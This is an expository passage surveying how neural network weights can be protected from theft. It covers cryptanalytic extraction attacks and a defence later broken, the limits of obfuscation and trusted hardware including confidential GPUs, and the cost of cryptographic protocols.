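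Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University studies how attackers can extract a model's weights from its outputs. In NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, he describes security as a constant back and forth in which attackers eventually get around defences. He and Ashley Kurian developed a defence that trains the neurons in a layer to resemble each other, and attacks lasting days failed against it. About a year later, Wu and colleagues changed how the attack groups its measurements and recovered all the weights of the protected layer in six small networks. Aysu also warns that adding a defence after someone has extracted a model's parameters is too late, which limits the benefit of improving defences as attacks improve.

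Some researchers support the third reading, that hiding works only with trusted hardware. Mercadier and colleagues consider software-only obfuscation insecure or infeasible and suggest their chip-based scheme for neural networks. Alpirez Bock and colleagues recommended tamper-resistant hardware for keys that must stay secret for a long time. This reading fits the cipher record well, but adding hardware does not guarantee security. Saini and colleagues assumed a flawless trusted execution environment and still recovered the secrets of a scheme that left scrambled weights outside it.

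A company could avoid that weakness by keeping the whole model inside protected hardware. Some recent GPUs, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell designs, support protected execution, so they could run a model without exposing scrambled weights. However, only customers with suitable hardware could use the product, and the weights would be only as safe as the chip. The simpler chip that Mercadier and colleagues prefer is far too slow for a language model. They suggest a faster chip or a network with fewer densely connected layers, but language models consist largely of densely connected layers.

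Cryptographic protocols offer proofs without trusted hardware. They let a company and a customer compute an answer together without the company revealing its weights or the customer revealing the input. Yang and colleagues note that these protocols are orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally. The protocols also require the company to take part in each computation, so they would not suit a customer who wants the model on site because their connection is unreliable.
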